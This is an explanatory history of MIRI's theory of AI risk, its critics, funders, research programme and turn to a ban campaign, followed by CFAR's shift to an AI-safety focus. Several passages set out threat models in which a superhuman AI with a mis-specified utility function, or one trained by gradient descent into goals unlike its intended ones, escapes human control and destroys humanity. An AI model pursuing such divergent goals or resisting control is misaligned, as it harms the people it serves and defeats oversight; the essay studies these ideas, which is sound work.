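By 2010 people influenced by the institute were filling the comments on Goertzel's blog with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everyone. Goertzel wrote the essay to answer what he called their "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds advanced AGI without first proving it safe is highly likely to end the human race. He had not found a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together from four premises:

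- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
- Human values are fragile, so a system with roughly human values could quickly develop into one with little respect for them.
- An AGI above a certain level would probably improve itself very rapidly, in a "hard takeoff" that people could not stop.
- A hard takeoff that did not start from a provably safe design would probably produce a system with no respect for people's right to exist.

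Goertzel accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity and found the premise about random minds plausible, but he doubted the other premises. Human values had changed many times and seemed robust to him, and he expected machines to approach human ability gradually, which would leave time to study them. He also doubted that anyone could prove a useful AGI safe, because the proof would depend on current physics, which scientists may revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. His own GOLEM design might allow such a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build. He wanted researchers to make simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics by experiment before deciding what to do next.

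This disagreement left little room for OpenCog inside the institute. Goertzel saw his experiments as the way to learn about safety, but if the Scary Idea was right, they put everyone's life at risk. Kitcher's argument for dividing researchers between approaches justifies funding work that will probably fail, but not work that the funder expects to do terrible harm if it succeeds. Goertzel himself wrote that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither build AGI nor publish theories of how to build it, and that this was why the institute's researchers were doing no practical AGI work.

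Goertzel's criticism led to a public argument with Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, who began a long written dialogue with him in January 2012 and published it. Goertzel argued that the standard mathematical case for reasoning by probability theory assumes a mind with unlimited computing power, and so does not apply to real machines. MIRI's mathematicians later spent years on a version of that problem.

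### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's reply

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which explained why he would not recommend the institute to donors. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to look at the institute. He posted the critique on LessWrong, a discussion site that had grown out of Yudkowsky's essays, so the institute's supporters would read it.

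Karnofsky first summarised the theory as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an AGI vastly more intelligent than people. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, and it will act to maximise that score. Nobody will be able to stop it. People value only a tiny part of what is possible, so almost any utility function chosen without great care would lead the AGI to wipe them out. It is therefore crucial to work out, before anyone builds AGI, how to write a function that fits what people want. The institute called a system with such a function "Friendly AI".

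Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if the institute built an AGI it believed to be friendly and a hundred of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the proof. By the institute's own reasoning, a small error in the utility function or in the system's picture of the world would be fatal, and complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool calculates which action would best serve some purpose and reports the result, while an agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one to the user, who can ignore it. Nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, so he expected advanced AI to do the same. By preparing only for agents, the institute might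 encourage people to build the more dangerous kind.

He also thought the theory depended on a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised programs kept improving instead, they might change the world so much that any theory written beforehand would be useless. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

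Karnofsky also had doubts about the organisation. He thought its staff believed, without good evidence, that they reasoned better than other people. He suspected that they therefore blamed critics' poor reasoning when their arguments were rejected, and that they put too much weight on shared preconceptions when hiring and when deciding whose feedback to take seriously. The organisation's open platform had attracted two famous supporters, Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but judging by their Summit talks, both seemed to disagree with the theory.

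He also saw little connection between the institute's goals and its daily work. After interviewing its staff, Karnofsky (2011) had noted that Vassar was planning a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as diet. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, out of a budget of $541,080. Karnofsky concluded that withholding donations would probably serve the institute's mission better than giving.

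In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) conceded much of the criticism of the organisation, agreeing that its arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to win endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. The institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit its books. But he defended the years of movement-building, arguing that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem, and that until very recently the institute had had neither.

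On tools and agents, Muehlhauser relied on a separate reply by Yudkowsky and conceded nothing. The argument was that advanced tools would have hidden dangers, so the world would need the same experts whether people built tools or agents. Agents would also be more powerful, and even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

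Muehlhauser did restate the theory without the hard takeoff, one of the premises Goertzel had attacked. He acknowledged that the institute's name and Yudkowsky's many arguments for a hard takeoff had made people think everything depended on it. In his version, machines would eventually do most tasks because people can copy and modify them easily. The machines would not necessarily do what people want, but research could improve the odds that they would if it started now. In Lakatos's terms, he had moved the hard takeoff from the theory's hard core to its protective belt.

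In 2013 the institute took the name MIRI and made technical research its main activity, as Karnofsky's complaint about its daily work had implied it should. His critique was at most part of the reason, because Muehlhauser had already begun reforms and wanted a research team as soon as he could pay for one. The critique affected the institute's work more than its beliefs, since the new research programme still assumed that the important systems would be agents, the assumption Karnofsky had attacked most directly.

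### What agent foundations assumed

The programme took shape through workshops. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a talk with Karnofsky, records Yudkowsky's plan to write up a list of open problems as fast as possible, perhaps on Facebook first. A year later MIRI published its first formal agenda, on agent foundations. In a passage reproduced in *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, its researchers argued that even a reliable agent would benefit people only if its designers could make it learn what they value. They thought theoretical work could begin long before anyone knew how to build such a system.

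In the textbook theory of decisions, an agent chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is the value of that outcome, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The formula treats the agent as standing outside its world, like a chess player looking down at a board, and as having unlimited time to calculate. A real AI would run on a computer inside the world it was reasoning about. It would be much smaller than that world, people or other programs could alter it, and it would have to predict its own behaviour. MIRI called the study of such systems "embedded agency".

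One problem was how to reason about mathematics with limited time. Before calculating the millionth digit of pi, a sensible person gives each possible digit a probability of about 0.1. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because the digit follows logically from the definition of pi, so the correct digit must have a probability of 1 and the rest 0.

In 2016 MIRI's researchers proposed a standard called logical induction, which treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. The reasoner buys and sells tickets that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and the price of each ticket is the probability it currently assigns to the statement. It meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Suppose the tickets pay out if a particular distant digit of pi is 7. If the reasoner kept pricing such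 tickets at $0.20, a trader could profit by continually selling them to it, so a reasoner that meets the standard must eventually settle near $0.10. The researchers proved that such a reasoner is possible in principle, although it is far too slow to use.

Another problem was how an AI could trust a successor. Suppose program A acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and must decide whether to build a more capable program B that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot check in advance every action that B will consider, so it needs a general proof that whatever B proves safe is safe. For every statement φ that an action is safe, A must prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true". Löb's theorem shows that a system of this kind can prove this only if it can prove φ itself. If A could prove it for every action, A could therefore prove every action safe, including unsafe ones.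 A can fully trust only a successor with weaker axioms than its own, so the axioms would get weaker with each generation.

These problems matter most if advanced AI pursues goals by explicit reasoning and designs its own successors. MIRI did not expect engineers to put its theorems into products. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, the executive director, Nate Soares, described the research's purpose as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, even the best mathematicians in 1700 had confused ideas about infinity, but a student today can learn coherent ones. Yudkowsky compared the state of alignment to a society trying to reach the Moon before it had discovered calculus or Newtonian mechanics.

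MIRI also assumed that engineers would not reach safety by gradually improving existing methods. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people developed goals of their own and invented birth control. Gradient descent, which trains modern AI by repeatedly adjusting a model's numbers to reduce its errors, might similarly produce a system whose goals differ from those it was trained to have. Soares argued that such a system would remain too opaque to align even if researchers made it far more reliable. On MIRI's theory, therefore, even a completely successful experiment on a current model might not reduce the main danger.

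The theory made progress hard for outsiders to see. Soares admitted that people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support them. Logical induction passes part of Lakatos's test for mathematical programmes, because uncertainty about mathematics was a real problem before MIRI worked on it. A funder soon spent months on the harder question of whether the solution brought anyone closer to safe AI.

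### Open Philanthropy's doubts and its grants

The funder was Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which Karnofsky then led. On 6 September 2016, in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he now took the risks of advanced AI much more seriously. The same day, MIRI (2016) announced its largest grant to date, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy.

Karnofsky gave his reasons in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignored the institute they must have strong arguments against it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and found that their colleagues mostly had no such arguments. Many were uninterested or afraid of looking unserious. In 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made much the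 same case as MIRI, more clearly and carefully. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it, but it won wide attention, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem.

Karnofsky also became less confident about tools. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, seemed like it might make agents easier to build than tools. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He credited MIRI with improving its operations in response to some of his complaints, but the evidence that changed his mind about the danger came mostly from other people.

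Open Philanthropy still had to decide whether MIRI's research was any good. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, preferably by newer staff, so that it could judge what extra researchers would add. Four concerned uncertainty about mathematics and one concerned programs that reason about programs like themselves. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the review ended with a day-long meeting.

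Most reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The paper on self-reference was an exception, and its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy summed up the five results as roughly what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

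MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much more discussion. The prediction came true, but it would have done so either way, so it was not evidence for the programme. It also meant that MIRI would not treat a bad review as evidence against the programme. Of the advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and was the most optimistic. His optimism might reflect deeper understanding, as Open Philanthropy suggested, or sympathy developed through working with MIRI.

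Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It instead gave $500,000 for one year and explained at length why it gave anything. It said its own judgement might be wrong, since few people were qualified to assess the work. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention, and the advisers agreed that this deserved some support. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about standard approaches, and Open Philanthropy thought the field would benefit from the variety if some researchers concentrated on how those approaches could fail, although MIRI's own staff mostly shared one outlook.

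In October 2017 Open Philanthropy made MIRI a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of its budget, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by one machine learning researcher whom others in the field considered outstanding. Taken together, the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It became more confident only that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable, given how different it was from other work. One enthusiast among many doubters is weak evidence that a programme will succeed, but a funder willing to back long shots doesn't need strong evidence. Open Philanthropy had also made other grants in the area by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

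The reviews had little visible effect on what MIRI studied. In May 2016, before the first grant, MIRI had announced a second agenda closer to mainstream machine learning, which Open Philanthropy hoped it would prefer. In 2017, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI began exploring new directions alongside agent foundations, consistent with its earlier hope of running several programmes at once.

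MIRI's methods became more varied, but it kept its account of the problem. The new projects included a search for an alternative to gradient descent that would be transparent from the start. MIRI now needed engineers as well as mathematicians, and Soares said it could relax its demand for an extremely close match in research taste. But he warned that anyone not excited by logical induction probably would not be excited by the new work.

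### Research in private

In November 2018 MIRI stopped publishing most of its research. Under its "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, it kept results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

Soares argued that publishing took time and did little good. He thought MIRI's work was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notebooks, which recorded observations about electricity and magnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations everyone could use. He also thought people who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood the purpose of the research.

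The other reason was the danger that a discovery about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries might resemble interval arithmetic, which tells a programmer how large the rounding errors in a calculation could be but does not make computers faster, while others might resemble probability theory, which helped people invent modern machine learning. Nobody could tell in advance which kind a new idea would be. Soares reported that some researchers had been avoiding whole areas of thought for this reason, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside.

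MIRI acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to attract and assess recruits, get advice from outside scientists and raise money. These were also the main ways outsiders could correct its mistakes. In 2016 the reviewers had at least had papers to read. Even the researchers in Zollman's ring shared results with their neighbours. If MIRI had discovered something useful, or failed in an instructive way, most other researchers would not have known.

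Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's move to secrecy was useful, if only because the community would see what happened (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018). MIRI kept its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, which in 2019 added $2,652,500 over two years and described the basic arguments for and against the grant much as it had before.

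In December 2020, Soares said in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the effort begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year earlier, MIRI had reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Soares did not know whether the staff had done the work badly, the subject was too difficult or the underlying theory was flawed. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. Some people left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved on to different experiments.

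The admission did not cover agent foundations, which continued in parallel. Scott Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for describing agents that year. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how to reason when none of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Another MIRI researcher, Evan Hubinger, published a comparison of 11 proposals for making advanced AI safe using methods close to existing ones. So MIRI had some internal variety even at its most committed, although its leaders remained very pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen.

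By MIRI's account, its leaders made the decision without prompting from any outside critic. They compared the pace of the work with the time they thought was left before someone built AGI, and decided it was too slow. Feyerabend had doubted that anyone could say when to give up on a struggling programme, but MIRI's theory included a deadline, and its leaders used it to cancel a project they might otherwise have continued for many more years.

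They considered turning MIRI into a home for diverse approaches, because they had become less sure which was best. They also considered committing to an entirely new one. Over the next two years they looked for better plans and supported research on a smaller scale, but neither idea became MIRI's main work.

### From research to a campaign

In 2018 MIRI had insisted that its only aim was progress on the core problems of alignment, and that it would leave persuasion to others. By 2023 its priorities had changed. OpenAI's GPT-4 was more capable than some MIRI staff had expected, so they thought they had even less time. Politicians and the public had also responded better than expected to warnings of extinction. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and the article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.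 Later that year Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive, attended a forum in the US Senate. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

Bourgon announced the new strategy in January 2024. MIRI would try to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It would also explain its views to a wide audience and continue some research, probably as a lower priority. Outsiders had influenced MIRI this time, but as a receptive audience rather than as critics of its theory.

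The announcement included a dissenting note from a staff member who thought research remained MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. This person wanted more experiments, more work on safety standards and more effort to influence AI companies and scientists, and did not expect substantial success with regulation in the next one to three years. Bourgon also reported a poll of most of MIRI's researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean 14.6, and one person answered 52. Few campaigning organisations publish their internal disagreements while announcing a campaign. The note and the poll showed that staff differed on strategy and timing, but the poll did not cover whether they accepted the underlying theory.

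At the end of 2024, MIRI stated that alignment research, including its own, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It thought an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments acted together internationally to suspend frontier AI research. It was hiring communications specialists and governance researchers, and had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. It did not know whether the funders of its mathematical research would also fund a campaign. It thought its new message, that people are nowhere near ready to build superintelligence and so should not build it, might attract more support than the old programme because it was simpler.

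Yudkowsky and Soares made the same argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's governance team, set out a detailed policy to stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe uses of AI. MIRI summarised the agreement's main measures as limits on the scale of AI training and restrictions on certain kinds of research.

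The campaign continued through 2026. In May, MIRI (2026) repeated that catastrophe was the most likely outcome if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), a June newsletter, introduced AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and listed six new papers by the governance team, along with television appearances and interviews. In October, MIRI updated a memo collecting signs that China was willing to negotiate about AI.

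MIRI still leaves some room for individual opinions. It publishes a series of articles under their authors' names, with a notice that they do not claim to speak for the whole organisation. Bourgon also agreed to debate the policy writer Dean Ball at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence, but a travel delay kept Ball away. Like the old Summits, the debate would have brought opponents together, but MIRI now attends such events to win support for a policy.

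The change of strategy also had critics. One reader of Bourgon's announcement predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical research that might have helped. Another asked whether staff hired for their mathematical ability and their hopes of solving alignment could do policy work. MIRI responded to the second concern by hiring new people. The first is harder to answer because it depends on how likely alignment research is to succeed, and MIRI's leaders disagree with much of the field about that.

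### The defence of a committed group

MIRI's defenders can point out that it worked on alignment for a long period when hardly anyone else did. A review panel in 2005 would probably have rejected the subject because no recognised experts supported it, as Karnofsky did in 2012. Yudkowsky and his colleagues continued because they were convinced. Kitcher credited du Toit, who defended continental drift, with the same kind of service. Open Philanthropy had serious doubts about MIRI's mathematics but accepted that MIRI had done this early work, and Karnofsky wrote that conversations with MIRI's supporters had introduced him to the problem in 2007.

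Commitment also hurt the cause. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or afraid to be associated with it. Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, reached many of them with similar arguments. Muehlhauser had described such a division of labour in 2012, saying that Bostrom's institute could bring academic credibility to the subject, while his own was freer to do unusual things. The history therefore supports having at least one committed group and another that can talk to its critics, more than it supports a field made up of organisations like MIRI.

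Another point in MIRI's defence is that it abandoned its programme openly. It told donors plainly that its largest research effort had failed and that the theory might be to blame, and it held no fundraiser that winter because it had no settled plan to offer. Many organisations would have quietly renamed the project. But MIRI had kept most of the technical work private, so other researchers could learn that the project had failed but could not work out why.

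MIRI gave up its approach to solving alignment but kept its theory that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably destroy humanity. Its campaign for a ban rests on that theory. MIRI's leaders treat their own slow progress, and the field's, as evidence that nobody will solve alignment in time. A sceptic can reply that the 2017 project tried to replace gradient descent altogether, so its failure shows little about whether engineers can make systems trained by gradient descent safe.

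## The Center for Applied Rationality and the end of its cause neutrality

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small charity in Berkeley, California, that teaches people techniques for reasoning better. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded it in 2012. Galef was its president until 2016, when Salamon took over, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. For its first four years CFAR had a reputation for cause neutrality, which means serving people without steering them towards a particular problem to work on. In December 2016 it announced that it would concentrate on AI safety.

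### What CFAR taught and why

A standard workshop brought about 25 guests to a shared house for four and a half days and cost $3,900. The classes taught short techniques that people could use on their own problems. In one, called "inner simulator", people imagine that a plan has failed and notice whether the failure surprises them. If it doesn't, the plan needs more work. A "trigger-action plan" pairs a cue with an intended action. For example, a person might plan to write for five minutes when they sit down at a desk.

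"Double crux" was probably the technique that spread furthest. Two people who disagree each look for a belief that would change their mind if it turned out to be wrong, and then try to find one that matters to both. Suppose two friends disagree about banning cars from a city centre. If one opposes the ban only because they think it would bankrupt the shops, and the other supports it only because they think it would not, they can look at what happened to shops in cities that have banned cars.

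CFAR at first offered its classes to adults in general and to gifted teenagers, and it planned randomised trials to test whether the training improved their lives. None of this concerned AI. Salamon later acknowledged that Galef and Smith had joined to build a cause-neutral organisation.

In a post for CFAR's 2025 fundraiser, Salamon wrote that she had also worked on CFAR, initially at Yudkowsky's suggestion, to give people worried about AI a community where they would feel less isolated. When she began working on AI risk in 2008, by her estimate, about twenty people were doing the work of five full-time staff. In the October 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy transcribed, Yudkowsky said MIRI's tactics were to hold research workshops and pass as much of its community-building as possible to CFAR.

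A commenter who knew Salamon gave a fuller account in *Ozy's thoughts on CFAR's mission statement*, a LessWrong discussion of a blogger's critique. The commenter said that Yudkowsky founded LessWrong largely because people reasoned too poorly about AI to help with it. When the site was not enough, MIRI started projects to teach rationality, and according to the commenter these took so much of its attention that it spun them off as CFAR. The commenter believed that Salamon sincerely wanted to help everyone reason better but always had AI in mind.

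The two aims are compatible as long as the same lessons serve both, and the commenter guessed that they no longer did. AI researchers have to judge weak evidence about events that have never happened, but most people who want to change jobs or keep better habits have little use for probability theory. CFAR became good at helping people with their lives but struggled to develop the lessons that Salamon thought AI safety needed.

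### The announcement of December 2016

On 3 December 2016 CFAR published Salamon's announcement of the new focus. Salamon argued that poor collective thinking held back work on AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did, so CFAR would train the fairly small groups of people working on threats to humanity's existence. The announcement listed AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who wanted to understand how thinking can succeed in a subject as confusing as AI safety. CFAR also roughly endorsed the account of AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, so it had now taken an official view of the danger as well as choosing whom to train. Salamon compared the change to Muehlhauser's reorganisation of the Singularity Institute.

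CFAR described its approach as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that it would make people's judgements more accurate instead of amplifying a message. It did not plan to tell students what to conclude. The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, if it rains, and 0.8², or 0.64, if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, so, as a reader pointed out, the slogan had the direction backwards. A more serious difficulty was that CFAR had chosen a subject in which it would be unusually hard to tell whether its students were becoming more accurate. Unlike a forecast of the next day's rain, a forecast of human extinction cannot be scored in time to learn from it.

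The general workshops would continue, with about as much development work as before. Salamon said this was because CFAR valued having an independent community of people interested in rationality and still needed the fees.

Nine days later Salamon explained which parts of cause neutrality CFAR would keep. Staff would give students all the information the students would want, even if staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead to the wrong conclusion. They would introduce students to skilled thinkers of any view, and let students develop their own values and arguments, whichever side these supported. CFAR should also avoid any method that would work less well if students knew about it.

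But CFAR would not pretend to have no views. It would look for people who could do more for AI safety if they reasoned better, and who were suited to its training. It would not emphasise every use of rationality equally or try to attract all kinds of people equally, because Salamon thought it was too small to do so without spreading itself thin and missing its best opportunities.

Under these promises, a public health researcher at a workshop could still expect a fair hearing, but CFAR would no longer make much effort to find public health researchers or develop lessons for them. Salamon also apologised for letting Galef and Smith join with the wrong expectations, which she blamed on poor planning rather than deceit. CFAR planned for Galef to run a small spin-off, Convergence, that would hold double-crux conversations and take no position on AI.

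Four days later, Salamon objected to the framing of *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (Zolayvar, 2016), which invited people to discuss the change. She said CFAR should be about "Rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk", and admitted that she hadn't worked out how to say this clearly. The phrase makes some sense as a strategy. If better thinking is what AI safety lacks, CFAR helps most by teaching it without aiming for a particular result. The main dispute was whether staff who are frightened of AI can teach that way.

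### Would the teaching stay honest?

The blogger Ozy illustrated the worry with an imaginary CFAR devoted to deworming, the treatment of children in poor countries for intestinal worms. In this example, knowing how to read a scientific study is an important part of rationality, but people who learn to do it become less enthusiastic about deworming. The staff might avoid teaching the skill, or they might try teaching it, notice the lost enthusiasm and conclude that the class makes people less rational.

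One commenter on Ozy's critique argued that if CFAR could not pass so elementary a test, it would fail even without a cause. But the staff in Ozy's example mistake a good result for a bad one without being careless or dishonest, since they are right to judge a class by its results. They could guard against the mistake by testing students' accuracy on questions unrelated to deworming, as long as they trusted the scores over their impressions. The same commenter also argued that if good reasoning does favour AI safety, teaching as though it did not would distort the subject too. That is true, but a school can stay neutral without denying the conclusion, as long as it leaves students to reach it themselves.

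A lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the earliest training camps in 2011 made a related objection. The lawyer argued that anyone can check the temperature to track global warming, but only experts can judge progress on AI risk. If CFAR trained the best experts and they came to see it as a source of wisdom, the lawyer asked, how many would still be able to accuse it of failure? The lawyer also expected CFAR to miss techniques that people with other interests might have invented.

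Several critics agreed with Salamon that AI safety was incredibly important, but told her that CFAR should stay neutral for that reason, since an explicit focus might put off the varied people it needed. One such person commented on CFAR's announcement. They had enjoyed the May workshop, and had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be, given that the two shared staff and an office. The commenter found AI safety's public image embarrassing and doubted much of MIRI's work, but was open to being convinced.

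Defenders argued a declared aim would help people coordinate. Suppose three people would each leave their jobs to start an AI safety institute, but only if the other two would join. At a general workshop, they cannot tell who has come because of AI and who wants to stop procrastinating, so each may go home without raising the idea. If everyone knows that everyone else came to work on AI safety, they can make plans that depend on one another. One defender thought this benefit was hard to measure and distrusted anyone who was confident it was small.

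The lawyer had already proposed a compromise that would capture much of it, in which CFAR could run workshops specifically for AI researchers while remaining neutral as an organisation. The question was then what CFAR would gain by going from about half AI work to being defined by it. The defender answered that staff and supporters, as well as participants, would be able to rely on one another's commitment. That might make CFAR more decisive, but fewer people inside the organisation would have a reason to notice if the commitment was a mistake.

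The other main defence was that if CFAR already put AI first, it was better to be honest about it than to hide it. Ozy agreed with that much. A reader who did not think AI safety important was glad that CFAR had been explicit but still disliked its goals. In 2025, a commenter on CFAR's relaunch pointed out that disclosure helps outsiders decide how far to trust a teacher but doesn't make the teacher less biased. The commenter added that people tend to trust someone more after hearing them admit a conflict of interest.

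Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, took a position between the two sides. He agreed that staff should not pretend to have no opinions, and that an organisation with views should not hide them. But he thought it should keep its identity small by taking positions only where it needed them, which would make the promise about information easier to keep. Salamon had partly persuaded him that an official view on AI had real benefits, and he remained unsure whether two separate organisations would be better. His rule is more practical for a small charity than the Kalven Committee's rule of near-silence. It might have allowed CFAR to say that AI safety deserved special attention without endorsing Bostrom's model.

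In an earlier comment on CFAR's first announcement, Cotton-Barratt had leaned towards leaving CFAR as it was and giving the AI work to a new organisation, much as Open Philanthropy had split off from GiveWell. One defender of the change thought instead that anyone who missed a neutral CFAR could found one, probably with CFAR's help, and a former donor promised to give it more than they had ever given CFAR. This works only if somebody founds one. Neutral organisations in the same community can also disappear one at a time, each for good reasons of its own. 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, had built its reputation on comparing the world's problems, and it too later chose to focus on AI. *The soul of EA is in trouble* treats that decision as perhaps the clearest sign of effective altruism's drift away from such comparisons.

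### Money, recruits and the "MIRI-ish" student

After 2016 CFAR ran recruiting workshops alongside its general ones. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), staff offered to explain why they did a lot of recruiting and education for alignment research but would not be happy doing only that. They also offered to discuss whether CFAR needed a less general name.

The best-known recruiting events, AI Risk for Computer Scientists, were part of MIRI's hiring process. Someone who helped run them described them in the comments on CFAR's relaunch. The website stated their purpose, and most or all participants had a technical interview beforehand. Circling, an exercise in which people talk openly about how they are feeling in one another's company, took up about a quarter of the time. Staff might spend days in deep personal conversation with a guest, then decide fairly quickly in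 a meeting that the guest was not good enough. The organiser thought they had handled this tension well and knew of nobody they had mistreated.

Salamon was more critical of the general workshops. In the 2025 post for CFAR, she wrote that she had been frightened about AI all the time and had attended workshops partly to "make progress" on it. She paid most attention to guests who might do good AI safety work, by which she meant people with mathematical or computing ability who were "thinking in MIRI-ish ways". She also favoured people who might donate, organise other alumni or spread the group's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in people with unfamiliar skills who might have broadened her outlook.

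Other staff and community leaders had similar preferences, and the alumni learned from them what kind of person the community admired. Salamon contrasted the result with the readers of Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated. She thought those readers had discussed a broad range of subjects in depth between 2007 and 2011 without becoming a school of thought. CFAR instructors could produce this effect without arguing for MIRI's theory, by remembering some guests better than others and inviting them back.

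Salamon also recalled that between 2014 and 2020 she would panic whenever a serious public discussion cast doubt on CFAR, because she believed many staff would lose heart if even a small minority said they were doing it wrong. She had tried to present CFAR as being run in the best possible way. If someone suggested an improvement, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it or make sure such people knew less about CFAR's plans next time.

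According to the same post, a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways. Effective altruists also paid a significant share of the workshop fees, some because they believed the training would make them better at doing good. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given CFAR more than $3.5 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million and Effective Altruism Funds more than $300,000.

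Donors' money probably did more to keep CFAR on its course than to set it. Salamon's own motive dates from the beginning, and if donors gave because CFAR already recruited for MIRI, they were rewarding a preference that its staff already had. But a truly neutral CFAR would have had to find other donors. The figures do not quite establish that donors had ended CFAR's neutrality long before it announced the change, because Salamon described 2012 to 2020 as a single period, which leaves unclear how much of the money came from AI donors before 2016.

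Even before the announcement, one of the donors who stopped giving in 2016 had held back because CFAR seemed biased in the causes it promoted. The classes were general, however, and two of the four founders had wanted a neutral organisation. Some alumni started companies that had nothing to do with AI, while others helped found the Future of Life Institute. The 2016 announcement mainly ended CFAR's public promise of neutrality. CFAR's choice of whom to encourage had probably never been neutral, and the announcement made it easier for prospective students to find that out.

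Salamon's account is limited evidence because she was recalling events from up to thirteen years earlier and raising money for a reformed CFAR, which looks better beside a flawed predecessor. But she was also admitting her own failures to donors, and the 2013 plan to pass MIRI's community-building to CFAR supports her main point.

### The relaunch

CFAR ran few programmes after 2020. In 2025 it announced two pilot workshops, one in California that November and one near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. They were the same length and size as earlier workshops and cost $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, to show that it did not claim to be the only one.

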